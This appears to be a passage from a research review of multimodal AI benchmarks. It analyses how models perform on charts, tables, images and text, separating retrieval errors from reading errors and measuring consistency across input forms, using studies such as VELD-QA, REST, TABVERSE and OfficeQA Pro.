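| Facts | 34 | 58.8% | 50.0% | 32.4% |
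| Statistics from charts and tables | 321 | 69.8% | 43.6% | 35.5% |

GPT-5's overall score is lower than its score on four of the six question types because statistical questions make up 43% of the benchmark. GPT-5 made 363 errors, 181 of them on statistical questions. Excluding statistical questions, it would score 57.3%.

Poor retrieval doesn't explain the low score on statistical questions. E5-V found the right item for 69.8% of them, more than for any other type except video questions, although Xu and colleagues write that the retrievers do badly on statistical questions. GPT-5 must therefore have been given the right chart or table for many of the statistical questions it got wrong. The weaker models have a different pattern of scores across question types. Ola, a small open model, scores higher on statistical questions (26.2%) than on metadata questions (21.4%).

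Results for the smaller groups of questions are less trustworthy. Of the 30 questions on text or symbols in context, E5-V found the right item for 13, yet GPT-5 answered 17 correctly. GPT-5 must have answered at least four without the intended evidence, either from other items, from its training or by luck. Xu and colleagues tried to remove questions that a model could answer without the source, but apparently some remained.

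### Easy questions asked many times

By late 2026, leading models did so well on simple questions that their single-try averages hardly differed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) therefore also measures consistency. Its 544 prompts, 58% of which include an image, form 136 families of four similar tasks. In one family, models must name the colours of certain letters in a picture of some words. Each of 18 models tried every prompt six times.

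Single-try accuracy is the share of all those attempts that were right. The stricter score estimates how often a model would get a whole family right if it tried each of the four prompts four times. If c of the six attempts at a prompt were right, the chance that four attempts drawn from the six are all right is

c(c − 1)(c − 2)(c − 3) ÷ (6 × 5 × 4 × 3).

The family's score is the product of this value over the four prompts. One miss in six reduces a prompt's value from 1 to 1/3, which also reduces the family's score to a third of what it would have been.

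| | Single try | Whole family, every time | Mathematics and symbols | Reasoning and language | Space and position | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 88.9% | 90.1% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 83.7% | 73.1% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 74.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 92.5% | 68.9% | 93.3% | 83.7% | 62.4% | 47.9% |

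The last four columns use the stricter score. Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Hydrogen score within a point of each other on a single try, but Hydrogen is 10 points ahead on mathematics and more than 14 points behind on vision. Every model is less consistent on families with images than on those without. The gap ranges from 8 points for GPT-6.2 Astra to 46 for Claude Fable 5.1.

Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of all wrong answers to visual perception, chiefly misjudged positions or directions (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). Claude Fable 5.2 assigned these causes, and Gemini 4 Carbon put the share at 72% when it repeated the work. The share depends on the mix of questions. Images accompany 58% of the prompts, so most errors would fall on prompts with images even if errors were spread evenly. After adjusting for this, wrong answers are still about twice as common on prompts with images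 as on those without, or more if some errors on image prompts have causes other than visual perception.

The profile also changes with how long the model reasons before answering. With little reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 55.1% on mathematics and 66.8% on vision. With a lot of reasoning, it scores 97.5% on mathematics and 69.9% on vision, so its weaker area switches from mathematics to vision.

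To be included, each prompt had to make at least one model on a test panel fail at least once. The results therefore show where failures occur among simple questions selected this way, not among a sample of ordinary questions.

### Which weaknesses recur

Across several benchmarks, models struggle with questions that require working with several numbers from a document, and with precise perception, especially counting. The first weakness appears in BRIDGE's comparative questions and, for GPT-5, in MultiHaystack's statistical questions. Perception errors dominate in Humanity's First Exam, and on Blind-Spots-Bench no model answers more than 57% of the 21 image-counting questions correctly. *WorldBench* (Yin, Krishnakumar and colleagues, 2026), whose 2,000 questions cover seven kinds of image, also lists counting among the common failures. The best model tested on it, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averages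 64.0%. But the evidence for both weaknesses is partly circular, because Blind-Spots-Bench, WorldBench and Humanity's First Exam all selected questions that earlier models had got wrong.

Whether charts are harder than tables depends on the model and the benchmark. In WikiMixQA, Gemini 2.0 Pro scores 23 points higher on tables than on charts. In BRIDGE, a later Gemini scores lower on tables (3.37) than on figures (4.07). Gemini may have become better at reading charts between the two versions. The figures in scientific papers may also be easier because the text around them often states what they show, or BRIDGE's table questions may be harder because more of them are comparisons. The published scores aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

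Part of the disagreement is about words. Take the question from the Tarn Engineering report about whether Valves or Service employed more people, which requires comparing two bars in a chart. Going by the published definitions, it would probably land in these groups:

| Benchmark | Group by task | Group by evidence |
|---|---|---|
| BRIDGE | Comparative | Figure |
| MultiHaystack | Statistical | Document |
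| WikiMixQA | None, as it needs only one chart | None |
| Humanity's First Exam | Vision | Text and image |
| WorldBench | None | Documents, charts and tables |

A model's weakness on "vision" in Humanity's First Exam and on "statistical" questions in MultiHaystack might therefore be the same weakness measured twice. The evidence groups are no easier to match across benchmarks. WorldBench puts documents, charts and tables in a single group, so its results can't be used to compare charts with tables. WikiMixQA counts maps with data on them as charts. MultiHaystack groups evidence by file type, so a scanned document can count as an image, and it also converts PDF pages and videos into images before giving them to a model.

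Some groupings also overlap. MEGA-Bench labels each task with every skill it requires, and object recognition applies to 303 of the 505 tasks. Because the skills' shares of tasks add up to more than 1, readers can't calculate the overall score from the skill scores or reweight them to match a user's mix of tasks.

### Other differences between strata

A low score on table questions doesn't show that the tables caused the errors. BRIDGE's table questions may also contain more comparisons, and their evidence may appear later in the paper, where results tables tend to be. In MEGA-Bench, the groups also differ in answer format. Some tasks offer a choice of options, while others require working code or exact coordinates, which a model can't guess. The problem remains even when a benchmark covers only one modality. *HumanSightBench* (2026) consists entirely of visual questions that people can answer,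 2,876 of them in seven categories, and the best of eight models gets only 65.6% right within three tries. The paper concludes that accuracy alone doesn't isolate the cause of an error.

Human scores offer a partial check on whether models do worse on questions with images simply because those questions are harder. Kelly and colleagues had four volunteers answer each of 315 candidate questions, then removed the questions that people found hard. Before that removal, people were right on 84% of the vision questions and 76% of the mathematical and symbolic ones. Models show the opposite pattern on the remaining questions, averaging 83% on vision and 98% on mathematics and symbols. So the models' trouble with images isn't just due to those questions being harder for everyone. However, the volunteers had no calculators or automatic character counters, and some of their errors were slips, such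 as leaving out a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence, so their lower score on symbols may reflect tedium more than difficulty.

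## Experiments that give the model the right page

A model can get a question about a long report wrong because it never saw the right page, or because it saw the page and misread it. A breakdown of scores can't distinguish these two errors. Researchers can separate them by running the same questions twice, once with the pages a retrieval system selects and once with the gold evidence.

In the Tarn Engineering example, accuracy with retrieved pages was 72% on one-page questions and 46% on three-page ones. With gold pages, both would rise to 90%. Retrieval errors therefore account for 18 points of lost accuracy on one-page questions and 44 on three-page ones, and reading errors account for the remaining 10 points on each.

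### VELD-QA's four settings

Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on a large scale in *VELD-QA*. Their annotators wrote 15,000 questions on 5,859 PDFs, split equally among charts, tables and "complex layouts", which are pages that mix text with tables, charts or figures. The chart documents are single pages. The others average 102 pages, of which the gold pages typically make up under 2%.

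Nine models answered 1,452 test questions in four settings. They received the question alone or with images of the gold pages, images of three pages chosen by a retrieval system, or every page. When given every page, the models read long documents in batches and then combined their findings. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers, giving half credit for partly correct ones.

| Accuracy (%) | Question only | Gold pages | Three retrieved pages | All pages |
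|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 | 81.7 | 74.9 | 79.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 18.1 | 81.2 | 74.9 | 78.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.9 | 80.2 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.0 | 76.0 | 71.3 | 72.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2 | 74.0 | 59.4 | 56.0 |
| MUSE Glimmer 30B | 13.2 | 73.9 | 66.4 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6 | 70.5 | 51.7 | 46.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 16.5 | 64.6 | 60.8 | 56.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.1 | 39.1 | 37.1 | 28.2 |

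With retrieved pages, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 25 points below full marks. Giving it the correct ("gold") pages recovers about 7 of those points, so most of the loss remains even without retrieval errors. Gemma 3 gains only 2 points from gold pages, probably because it reads so poorly that having the right page often doesn't help.

The overall figures understate how much searching lowers scores, because they include chart questions, whose documents are one page long and leave nothing to search for. If none of Claude Opus 5.5's 7-point loss comes from chart questions, its loss on the remaining questions is between 9 and 10 points. The retrieved column also puts the newest models at a slight disadvantage. Sourati and colleagues paired the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra with a retrieval system that put 82.9% of the gold pages in its top three, compared with 88.3% for the system they used with the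 other models.

### Extra pages as a distraction

Retrieval can miss gold pages, and it usually returns irrelevant pages too. Sourati and colleagues separated the two effects by looking at questions where the three retrieved pages included all the gold pages. On these, the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored only 2 to 4 points lower than with gold pages alone. When a gold page was missing, they scored 35 to 39 points lower. For these models, then, most of the gap comes from missing gold pages.

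Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 26 points even when it had all the gold pages, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 20. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. A reader who simply subtracted the scores would wrongly blame the retrieval system, because the models mainly failed to read the right page correctly when other pages were present.

*Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) found the same effect as *VELD-QA*. The accuracy of the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 54.4% with all the gold pages and no others to 43.2% with up to 18 other pages added.

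Extra pages don't always distract a model, though. *Text, Pixels, or Both?* (Pottanigari, Kharaghani and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models from Google and OpenAI on documents of up to 50 pages from MMLongBench-Doc, a public benchmark of long PDFs. Working from page images, the models averaged 65.9% with the gold pages and 65.6% with the whole document, so having to find the right page seems to barely affect their accuracy in documents of that length. The *VELD-QA* documents are often much longer, and there even the three strongest models score 2 to 5 points lower when given the whole document.

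### Tables remain hard on the right page

When models are given the correct pages, the best score on *VELD-QA*'s table questions is 76.0%, compared with 88.9% on complex layouts. Table questions make up 37% of the test but 62% of the questions that no model fully answers. The published percentages imply that about 15% of table questions and about 6% of the others got no full answer from any of the nine models. Some of these questions may have wrong reference answers, in which case correct answers would be marked wrong.

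In the full dataset, 37% of the complex-layout questions cite a table. The 13-point difference therefore doesn't isolate the effect of tables, and the two groups also contain different questions and documents.

The breakdown by question type within each modality is more informative. Xiang and colleagues also found low scores on tables in BRIDGE, but they couldn't tell whether tables or comparisons caused them, because they had no scores for each combination of modality and question type. *VELD-QA* sorts its chart and table questions into descriptive (asking for a fact), comparative, and analytical (asking for filtering, calculation or interpretation). On tables, the nine models with retrieved pages score on average 24.6 points lower on comparative questions than on descriptive ones, and 28.2 points lower on analytical questions. On charts, they score lower than on descriptive questions only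 on analytical ones, by 13.0 points.

The difficulty is specific to comparison questions about tables, so a score for all comparisons or all tables would obscure it. One plausible reason is that a reader can compare two bars by seeing which is taller, but has to find the right cells among dozens to compare two table entries. The gaps are similar when the models are given the gold pages, so retrieval doesn't cause them.

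Guessing probably exaggerates the contrast by making chart comparisons look easier than they are. Without the document, no model gets more than 4.2% on table questions, but Claude Opus 5.5 gets 21.4% overall, which implies at least 31% on the chart and layout questions. Sourati and colleagues note that some chart questions have only two possible answers.

The grader could also favour some question types. A second model, GPT-5.5, regraded 3,323 answers and gave the same mark to 88.9% of them. That agreement is high enough to trust gaps of 25 points, but grading errors could easily produce a difference of two or three points between question types.

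### The worst cell: tables in financial reports

The lowest scores in *VELD-QA* appear when the table questions are split by document type. On tables in financial reports, the nine models average 17.1% with retrieved pages and 28.9% with gold pages. On tables in academic and scientific documents, they average 61.7% and 74.3%. Gold pages add about 12 points in both cases, so retrieval explains little of the 45-point gap between the two kinds of table.

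*PILAR* (2026) reports a similar result for a different split. Giving Qwen3-VL-8B the text of the gold pages raised its score from 40.0 to 48.6 on questions classed as textual and from 17.1 to 26.4 on those classed as visual, so the gap between the two groups hardly changed.

To find out what goes wrong when a model reads the right page, Sourati and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same gold pages as before and added the relevant tables as text, taken from spreadsheets their annotators had transcribed by hand. Accuracy rose from 27.7% to 68.5% on financial tables, by 5.7 points on academic tables, and by 13.2 points on all table questions together.

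The questions and the calculations they require stayed the same, so GPT-5.4 could evidently do the reasoning for many financial questions that it got wrong from the page image alone. Its low score on financial tables comes mostly from failing to read the right numbers under the right headings.

"Reading" here includes picking the right table on the page, matching each figure to its row and column, and recognising the digits. The transcription helps with all three steps, including the first, because the annotators transcribed the tables that the questions are about. A system in ordinary use wouldn't have this help, so the 41-point gain is an estimate of how much goes wrong in reading, not a prediction of what text extraction software would achieve.

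Image resolution may account for part of the gain from transcriptions. GPT-5.4 received pages at 150 dots per inch, which makes a digit in 7-point type roughly 10 pixels tall. In *Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems*, going from the lowest to the highest resolution raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on table questions by 17.1 points when the model had only images, but added nothing when it also had the text. Sharper images might therefore have given GPT-5.4 some of the same gain as the transcriptions, though the lowest resolution in that experiment was very coarse.

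### Finding the right place on the page

A model with the right page still has to find the right part of it. Xia, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Found but Not Read*, tested this step with a very small model, Qwen3-VL-2B. They gave it 16 page images per question, which included all the gold pages for 2,344 of 2,346 questions. Adding text that ordinary character-recognition software had extracted from the same pages raised accuracy by 13 to 16 points.

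They also tried two image-only aids. Cropped images of the passages that the software had extracted recovered about 90% of the gain, while red boxes drawn around the same passages on the full pages recovered none. The crops contained only pixels the model already had, so it could read the passages but couldn't find them among 16 dense pages. This explanation may apply less to GPT-5.4, which is far more capable and usually had only one or two pages to look at.

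*DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that the main bottleneck is extracting facts and that locating the relevant region matters less. Feng and colleagues gave four models the gold pages, then added the positions of the relevant regions, and finally added the facts in those regions. Gold pages added 4.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11.6 for the open model Qwen3-VL-235B. The positions added very little. The facts gave the largest gain for every model and raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 92.0%.

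That conclusion seems too strong. *DocScope* gave the positions as coordinates written in the prompt, which are even less direct than the red boxes that failed to help Qwen3-VL-2B. A model that can't use coordinates may still benefit from having the region cut out for it. The list of facts also tells the model which numbers matter, so the model no longer has to locate or recognise them. The experiment does show that most of the loss occurs before the final reasoning step. *WildTableBench* (2026) tested photographed and other real-world table images, and nearly all models there also made most of their errors in locating or recognising cells.

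### What exact tables leave unsolved

Even with the transcriptions, GPT-5.4 misses almost a third of the marks on financial tables. The published results don't explain why. The model may have misunderstood questions or miscalculated. Sourati and colleagues had turned off its extended reasoning, which probably made such errors more common. Other possible causes are wrong reference answers, grading errors, and information outside the table, such as units or footnotes.

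Hamdi, Tamasna and Paquet (2026), in *DenTab*, offer a cleaner test of reading against reasoning, though on smaller models. They asked 2,208 questions about photographed and scanned tables from French dental estimates. Each question came with an image of the table in one run and an exact transcription of the whole table in the other. There was no page to find, and the transcription didn't favour any particular question. These are results for the strongest model and for a weaker one:

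| Accuracy (%), image → exact text | Qwen3-VL-32B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a value | 82.9 → 97.2 | 54.8 → 98.8 |
| Read a printed total | 93.3 → 94.5 | 50.9 → 73.9 |
| Add up a column | 68.5 → 76.8 | 36.5 → 61.1 |
| Subtract one derived amount from another | 48.5 → 55.1 | 11.7 → 32.1 |

Giving models the exact text of the table removes nearly all their errors on lookup questions, so those errors came from misreading the table. But even with the exact text, the best model still fails on 45% of subtraction questions, such as finding the difference between the sums of two columns. A single score for "table questions" would combine these two weaknesses, which have different remedies.

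Hamdi and colleagues then had the models write a short program for each arithmetic question, which a computer ran on the exact table. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on subtractions rose from 18.9% to 60.1%. Many of its errors were therefore in calculation, which newer models that reason at length or run code should handle better. It still got about 40% of the subtractions wrong, which must have other causes, such as choosing the wrong columns or misunderstanding the question.

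### Improvements that an average hides

The same breakdowns show where a better search system helps. SimpleDoc retrieves ten pages, ranks them again using summaries, and can repeat the search if it hasn't found enough. Sourati and colleagues compared it and several other systems with ordinary three-page retrieval, using GPT-5.4 throughout. The table gives the change in percentage points:

| | All questions | Charts | Tables | Complex layouts |
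|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleDoc | +3.5 | +1.9 | +8.0 | +1.0 |
| MDocAgent | +2.2 | −1.3 | +8.4 | −0.1 |
| All pages | −2.0 | −6.6 | +3.8 | −2.9 |
| Gold pages | +4.5 | −1.6 | +10.2 | +5.2 |

SimpleDoc's overall gain of 3.5 points looks modest for a system that costs 20 times as much per question. On tables it gains 8 points, but MDocAgent gains about as much at 2.6 times the cost of ordinary retrieval. Reading all the pages helps on tables, though it looks like a mistake on average.

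The chart column helps show how far to trust small differences. For chart questions, the gold page and the retrieved page are the same single page, and the prompts were identical, yet the scores differ by 1.6 points. SimpleDoc's 1.9-point difference on charts may just be the same kind of variation. The 6.6-point loss in the all-pages row can't come from the evidence either, so it presumably reflects a difference in prompts or processing.

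An average can also hide a gain and a loss that cancel out. When Xia and colleagues added extracted text to page images on MMLongBench-Doc, overall accuracy rose by 0.4 points. Among questions with a single kind of evidence, accuracy rose by 8.5 points when the evidence was text and fell by 4.6 points when it was a chart or figure.

### OfficeQA Pro: the same design with machine-made transcriptions

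The main doubt about *VELD-QA*'s transcriptions is that people made them specifically for the tables used in the questions. *OfficeQA Pro* (Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using software to convert whole pages into text. Its 133 questions concern US Treasury bulletins, an 89,000-page archive full of dense financial tables. Given only the question, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored under 3%. Given the correct pages as PDFs, they scored 57.1%, 36.1% and 52.6%, respectively. Given the converted text of those pages, they scored 65.4%, 57.1% and 56.4%.

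The gains support the view that reading financial tables is a problem in itself, even when no human points to the right table. But the gains vary a lot, and the test has so few questions that Gemini's gain amounts to five more correct answers. Some caution is also warranted because Databricks, the company behind the benchmark, sells the conversion software. However, the researchers had removed questions that two earlier systems both answered correctly from converted text, which if anything makes the converted text look less helpful.

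Opsahl-Ong and colleagues also tested the models as agents that could search files and run code, with either the whole archive or only the gold pages:

| Accuracy (%) | Archive, PDF | Archive, converted | Gold pages, PDF | Gold pages, converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1 | 54.1 | 60.9 | 66.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.1 | 56.4 | 54.9 | 65.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.1 | 29.3 | 39.1 | 46.6 |

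Giving GPT-5.4 the gold pages adds 18.8 points when the documents are PDFs but only 9.0 when they are converted text. Converted text is easier to search as well as easier to read, so the two effects overlap. The share of the loss attributed to finding the right page therefore depends on whether the researchers supply the gold pages or convert the documents first. For Claude Opus 4.6, the order makes no difference because gold pages add 12.8 points in either format.

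Even in the best setting, a third of the answers were wrong. Most of the agents' remaining errors came from rounding too early or applying the wrong statistical formula, which better search or reading would not fix.

Gold evidence can also make a question easier than its writer intended. In *CrossModalQA* (2026), some questions require the model to work out from text which person or thing to look for, and then to find a picture of it. GPT-4o did better with the gold images alone than with the gold images and texts together. *CrossModalQA* attributes this to the right image giving away the answer to the earlier step. A gold-evidence score on such questions can therefore overstate how well a model reads and combines its sources.

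## Experiments that show the same content in different forms

Even when given the right page, a model may do worse on table questions than on text questions because the table questions are harder. A matched experiment rules this out by asking the same question about the same information in two or more forms. For example, a researcher could give the model the revenue table from Tarn Engineering's report as text with markup in one run and as an image in another, asking both times by what percentage Pumps revenue fell. The arithmetic is the same both times, so its difficulty can't explain a difference in score.

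These experiments keep the evidence modality fixed and change the input modality, but other things can change too. A picture has a font and a resolution, markup has a syntax, and the model may write a longer answer to one than to the other.

### The same table as text and as an image

*TABVERSE* (Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compares six forms of the same table, consisting of three markup versions (HTML, LaTeX and Markdown) and an image made from each. Its 700 test questions come from five older datasets, including HybridQA, and each needs only one table. The scores below are averaged separately over the three text versions and the three images, and differences were calculated before rounding.

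| | Images (%) | Text (%) | Gain from text, exact match | Gain from text, lenient marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.3 | 65.4 | 0.0 | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.1 | 57.6 | +2.5 | +3.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 45.6 | 52.6 | +7.0 | +8.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 41.6 | 42.9 | +1.3 | +8.6 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 48.2 | 46.4 | −1.8 | +2.6 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 42.1 | 37.3 | −4.8 | −4.4 |

By exact match, Gemini 3 Flash scores the same with text and images, Gemma-3-27B scores 7 points higher with text, and six of the 13 models that accept both forms score higher with images. But much of the advantage for images comes from the scoring method. The models are instructed to give only the answer, and exact match gives no credit for a correct answer inside a sentence. Ahsan and colleagues also report a lenient score, which counts a response as correct if the complete reference answer appears anywhere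 in it. Under lenient scoring, Ministral is the only one of the 13 that still does better with images.

Some models evidently add more words around the answer when the table comes as text, which lowers their exact-match scores. Lenient marking favours long responses, because they have more chances to include the right answer among wrong ones. For the wordier models, the real gain from text is probably between the two figures.

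### Question categories and difficulty labels

The 700 questions are split equally into seven categories. Models do best at verifying statements about a table and worst at listing several items and at counting or arithmetic. This holds for both image and text input, so modality isn't what makes those categories hard. Gemini 3 Flash also has similar category scores in both forms. Some of the difference between categories comes from guessing and marking, because a guess is right half the time on a verification question, while a list has to match the whole reference set.

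The way Ahsan and colleagues balanced the test also affects the category scores. They labelled half the questions in each category "hard", based on answers from two of the tested models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each answered every question from each of the three images, and a question counted as hard if at most three of the six answers were right. The two models' combined accuracy is therefore at most 50% on hard questions and at least 67% on easy ones. If the scored answers are the same as the labelling answers, their combined image accuracy in every category has to fall between 33% and 75%, however difficult that kind of question usually is. The true differences between categories could be larger than the test can show.

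The labels may also bias the comparison towards text. If hard questions are rarer in the full pool of 6,097 than in the balanced test, the test overrepresents questions that these two models got wrong as images. Some of those errors were probably due to chance and wouldn't carry over to the text versions. Gemini 3 Flash gains nothing from text despite this possible advantage, so its ability to read clean table images seems real.

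The gap is wider on a separate set of tasks about the table's structure, such as counting rows or finding the first cell. Gemma-3-27B averages 39.8% on these from images and 59.2% from text. *MInfoVisQA* (2026) points out that markup shows where each row and cell begins, whereas a model given an image has to recover that structure before it can use the contents. Some errors have causes other than misreading the image. Gemini 3 Flash counts the columns correctly in at least 94.9% of images but the rows in at most 6.5%, probably because it includes the header row.

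### Agreement between forms

A model can have the same average score on two forms of the same questions and still get different questions right in each. *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares answers question by question. Its benchmark, REST, presents each question as text, as an image of that text, and with one part as text and the rest as an image. The questions come from the knowledge test MMLU, the science test ARC, a set of mathematical word problems, and 150 newly written puzzles that require solving a system of equations. All the prompts ask for step-by-step reasoning.

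Each of the 15 models also had to transcribe the image. The main results for a model include only the questions on which it got every letter and digit right. Three measures summarise them:

- The render-equivalence rate (RER) is the share of questions to which the model gives the same answer in all three forms. Agreement on a wrong answer counts too.
- The cross-modality failure rate (CFR) starts from the questions that the model gets right in at least one form. It is the share of these that the model gets wrong in at least one other form.
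- Max modal coverage (MMC) is the share of all questions that the model gets right in at least one form.

GPT-5-mini is the most consistent model, with an RER of 90.7% and a CFR of 8.7%. Microsoft's small model Phi-4 has an RER of 14.9% and a CFR of 82.3%, so whether it gets a question right usually depends on which version it receives. Most of the 15 models tested are small or inexpensive ones from 2025 or earlier. Van Sprang and colleagues also tried two open models with more than 70 billion parameters, which were only slightly more consistent than smaller ones.

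On the equation puzzles, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 48.0% with text, 46.0% with the mixed form and 48.7% with images. Someone who saw only these averages would conclude that the form makes no difference. Yet its RER is 24.7%, its CFR is 65.4% and its MMC is 71.3%. With 150 puzzles, these figures are enough to work out how many it solved in each number of forms:

| Forms in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved the puzzle | Puzzles |
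|---|---|
| All three | 37 |
| Two | 33 |
| One | 37 |
| None | 43 |

The model solved 37 puzzles in every form, or 24.7% of the total. This equals the RER, so the model never gave the same wrong answer in all three forms. It solved 107 puzzles in at least one form, but no more than 73 in any single form.

### What a repeat-run baseline would add

These counts don't yet show that the form determines whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B solves a puzzle, because its results might vary just as much when the form stays the same.

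Suppose a model always solves 17% of the puzzles, never solves 21%, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the other 62%, whatever the form. It will score about 48% in every form, solve about 25% of the puzzles in all three forms, and solve about 71% in at least one. These results almost exactly match Qwen2.5-VL-7B's, even though form has no effect in this example.

A repeat-run baseline would measure how often a model disagrees with itself within one form. It should present each puzzle as text in three slightly different wordings or layouts, because even a trivial change to the prompt can alter the course of a long calculation. Repeating an identical prompt would reveal little, since van Sprang and colleagues set the temperature to 0 wherever they could. Temperature controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, and at 0 the same prompt gives nearly the same answer every time. If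 the model gave the same answer to all three texts 90% of the time, most of the disagreement in REST would come from the change of form. If it did so only 25% of the time, changing the form would add nothing to the disagreement that small changes in the text already cause.

An extension called REST+ provides part of such a baseline by presenting 1,085 MMLU questions as text and as ten images that differ in font, resolution or colour. GPT-5-mini's RER is 67.6% on REST+, compared with 85.8% on the MMLU questions in REST. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because more versions create more chances for inconsistent answers. But only one of the eleven versions is text, so much of the additional inconsistency must be between images.

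*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (Lee, Yoon and Kim, 2026) gave 13 models passages that contradicted their answers from memory, either as text or as an image of the same text. A model counted as following a passage only if it did so in all three attempts. On one dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the image 2.5 times as often as the text, and GPT-5.4 about 1.4 times as often. Chance is unlikely to explain a ratio of 2.5 unless both rates are very low. However, the three-attempt rule also lowers the score of any form that makes answers more variable, so the ratio reflects consistency as well as the tendency to follow the passage. The preference for images also isn't universal, since GPT-4o followed the image more on one dataset and the text more on the other.

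### Misread text

Misreading of images can explain very little of the inconsistency in REST. Leaving out the questions that a model transcribed wrongly raises Phi-4's RER from 14.5% to 14.9% and doesn't change GPT-5-mini's. Models might still read an image less accurately while solving a problem than while transcribing it, but telling them to transcribe before solving had mixed results. On the equation puzzles, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's image accuracy by 10.1 points and lowered Gemma-3-12B's by 5.3.

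Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, also found that transcription errors predict accuracy poorly. When seven models transcribed images and then solved the transcribed problems, the correlation between error rate and accuracy was only 0.16. A few errors can matter a great deal if they fall on a minus sign or a variable name.

The two studies found different effects of font. In REST+, changing the font moved most models' accuracy by less than 2 points. Sun and colleagues found changes of up to 38 points. A handwriting font lowered accuracy the most, even though two models they checked misread at most 6.1% of the handwritten words. They suggest that the results differ because REST measures consistency, not accuracy. That can't be the whole reason, since van Sprang and colleagues also compared accuracy across fonts. Differences in the fonts, questions and prompts seem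 a more likely explanation. REST+ uses only multiple-choice questions, and its prompts ask for step-by-step reasoning.

### Skipped reasoning

Sun and colleagues attribute most of the gap between text and image accuracy to models reasoning less when a problem comes as an image. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 617 characters per answer from text and 32 from images. Its accuracy was 93.6% from text and 30.7% from images. When it first transcribed the image and then received its own transcription as a text question, it scored 94.8%, which shows that it could both read and solve the problems.

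Small changes to the prompt can have the same effect. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 95.1% on these problems as text and 94.9% when both the problem and the instruction were in the image, but 4.5% when the problem was in the image and the instruction was text. Misreading can't plausibly explain this 90-point drop, because the model read the same problems from images without trouble when the instruction was also in the image.

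Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on images of text problems, paired with the model's own correct solutions to the text versions. Its image accuracy rose from 30.7% to 92.7%. They left the visual encoder unchanged, so the image tokens must already have contained the information the model needed. This makes skipped reasoning the best-supported of the proposed causes, since adding the missing reasoning nearly closed the gap between image and text accuracy.

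But this explanation applies only to some models and settings. GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher on problems shown as images (96.5%) than on the same problems shown as text (95.8%). A missing request for reasoning also can't explain the inconsistency in REST, because every prompt there asked for reasoning. In TABVERSE, the prompts told models not to explain their answers in either form. This may be one reason its gaps are small, because models couldn't benefit from reasoning more about the text version.

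A model that writes out its reasoning may not check it against the image. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (Lyu, Shi and Wang, 2026) inserted a false statement, such as the wrong colour for a cap, at the start of ten models' reasoning. It counted only questions that a model had answered correctly from both the image and a text version without the false statement. For questions about photographs, the models overcame the false statement 50% of the time with the image and 86% with a written description. For charts, they did so 69% of the time with the image and 79% with the data table. For mathematics problems, the figures were 78% with the image and 87% with text. Equal accuracy on image and text versions of a test may therefore hide a difference in how well models catch mistakes in their reasoning.

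### Internal representations and training

van Sprang and colleagues propose that inconsistency arises when a model represents the same content differently depending on its form. To test this, they gave open models 1,000 pictures and the written names of the objects in them. For every picture and every name they averaged the model's internal vectors, and then checked how often the vector closest to a picture's was that of the correct name. Models that matched more pairs tended to have a higher RER. This is only a correlation across models, and better training could improve both figures without one causing the other.

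Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, went further by changing the internal vectors, though they compared audio with images, not text with images. In three models they found a component of the vectors from which they could predict whether the two forms would lead to different answers. This component wasn't a constant offset between audio and image vectors. Shifting the vectors along it hardly affected the answers, but the answers diverged when they shifted, for only one form, the component that encodes the answer. An internal difference can therefore predict inconsistency without causing it, and the correlation in REST may not be causal either.

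Training data could also favour text. Most multimodal models start as language models, and some may have memorised public benchmark questions in text form. The equation puzzles in REST test for memorisation because they are new. Phi-4 does better with text on the three older question sets, but on the puzzles it scores 17.3% with images and 13.3% with text. This is consistent with memorisation, although the difference is only six puzzles. Six of the 15 models score higher on the puzzles with images than with text, so van Sprang and colleagues' conclusion that models are inherently better with text, even on new questions, seems too strong.

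*TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that training matters. It replaced words in MMLU questions with pictures of the things the words name, and the accuracy of 42 models fell by 19.6 points on average. Adding blank images to the original text changed accuracy by at most one point, so longer input wasn't the cause. Pictures of the written words lowered accuracy much less than pictures of the things, which suggests that most of the loss came from difficulty working out what a picture stood for. Training models on questions that mix words and pictures narrowed the gap.

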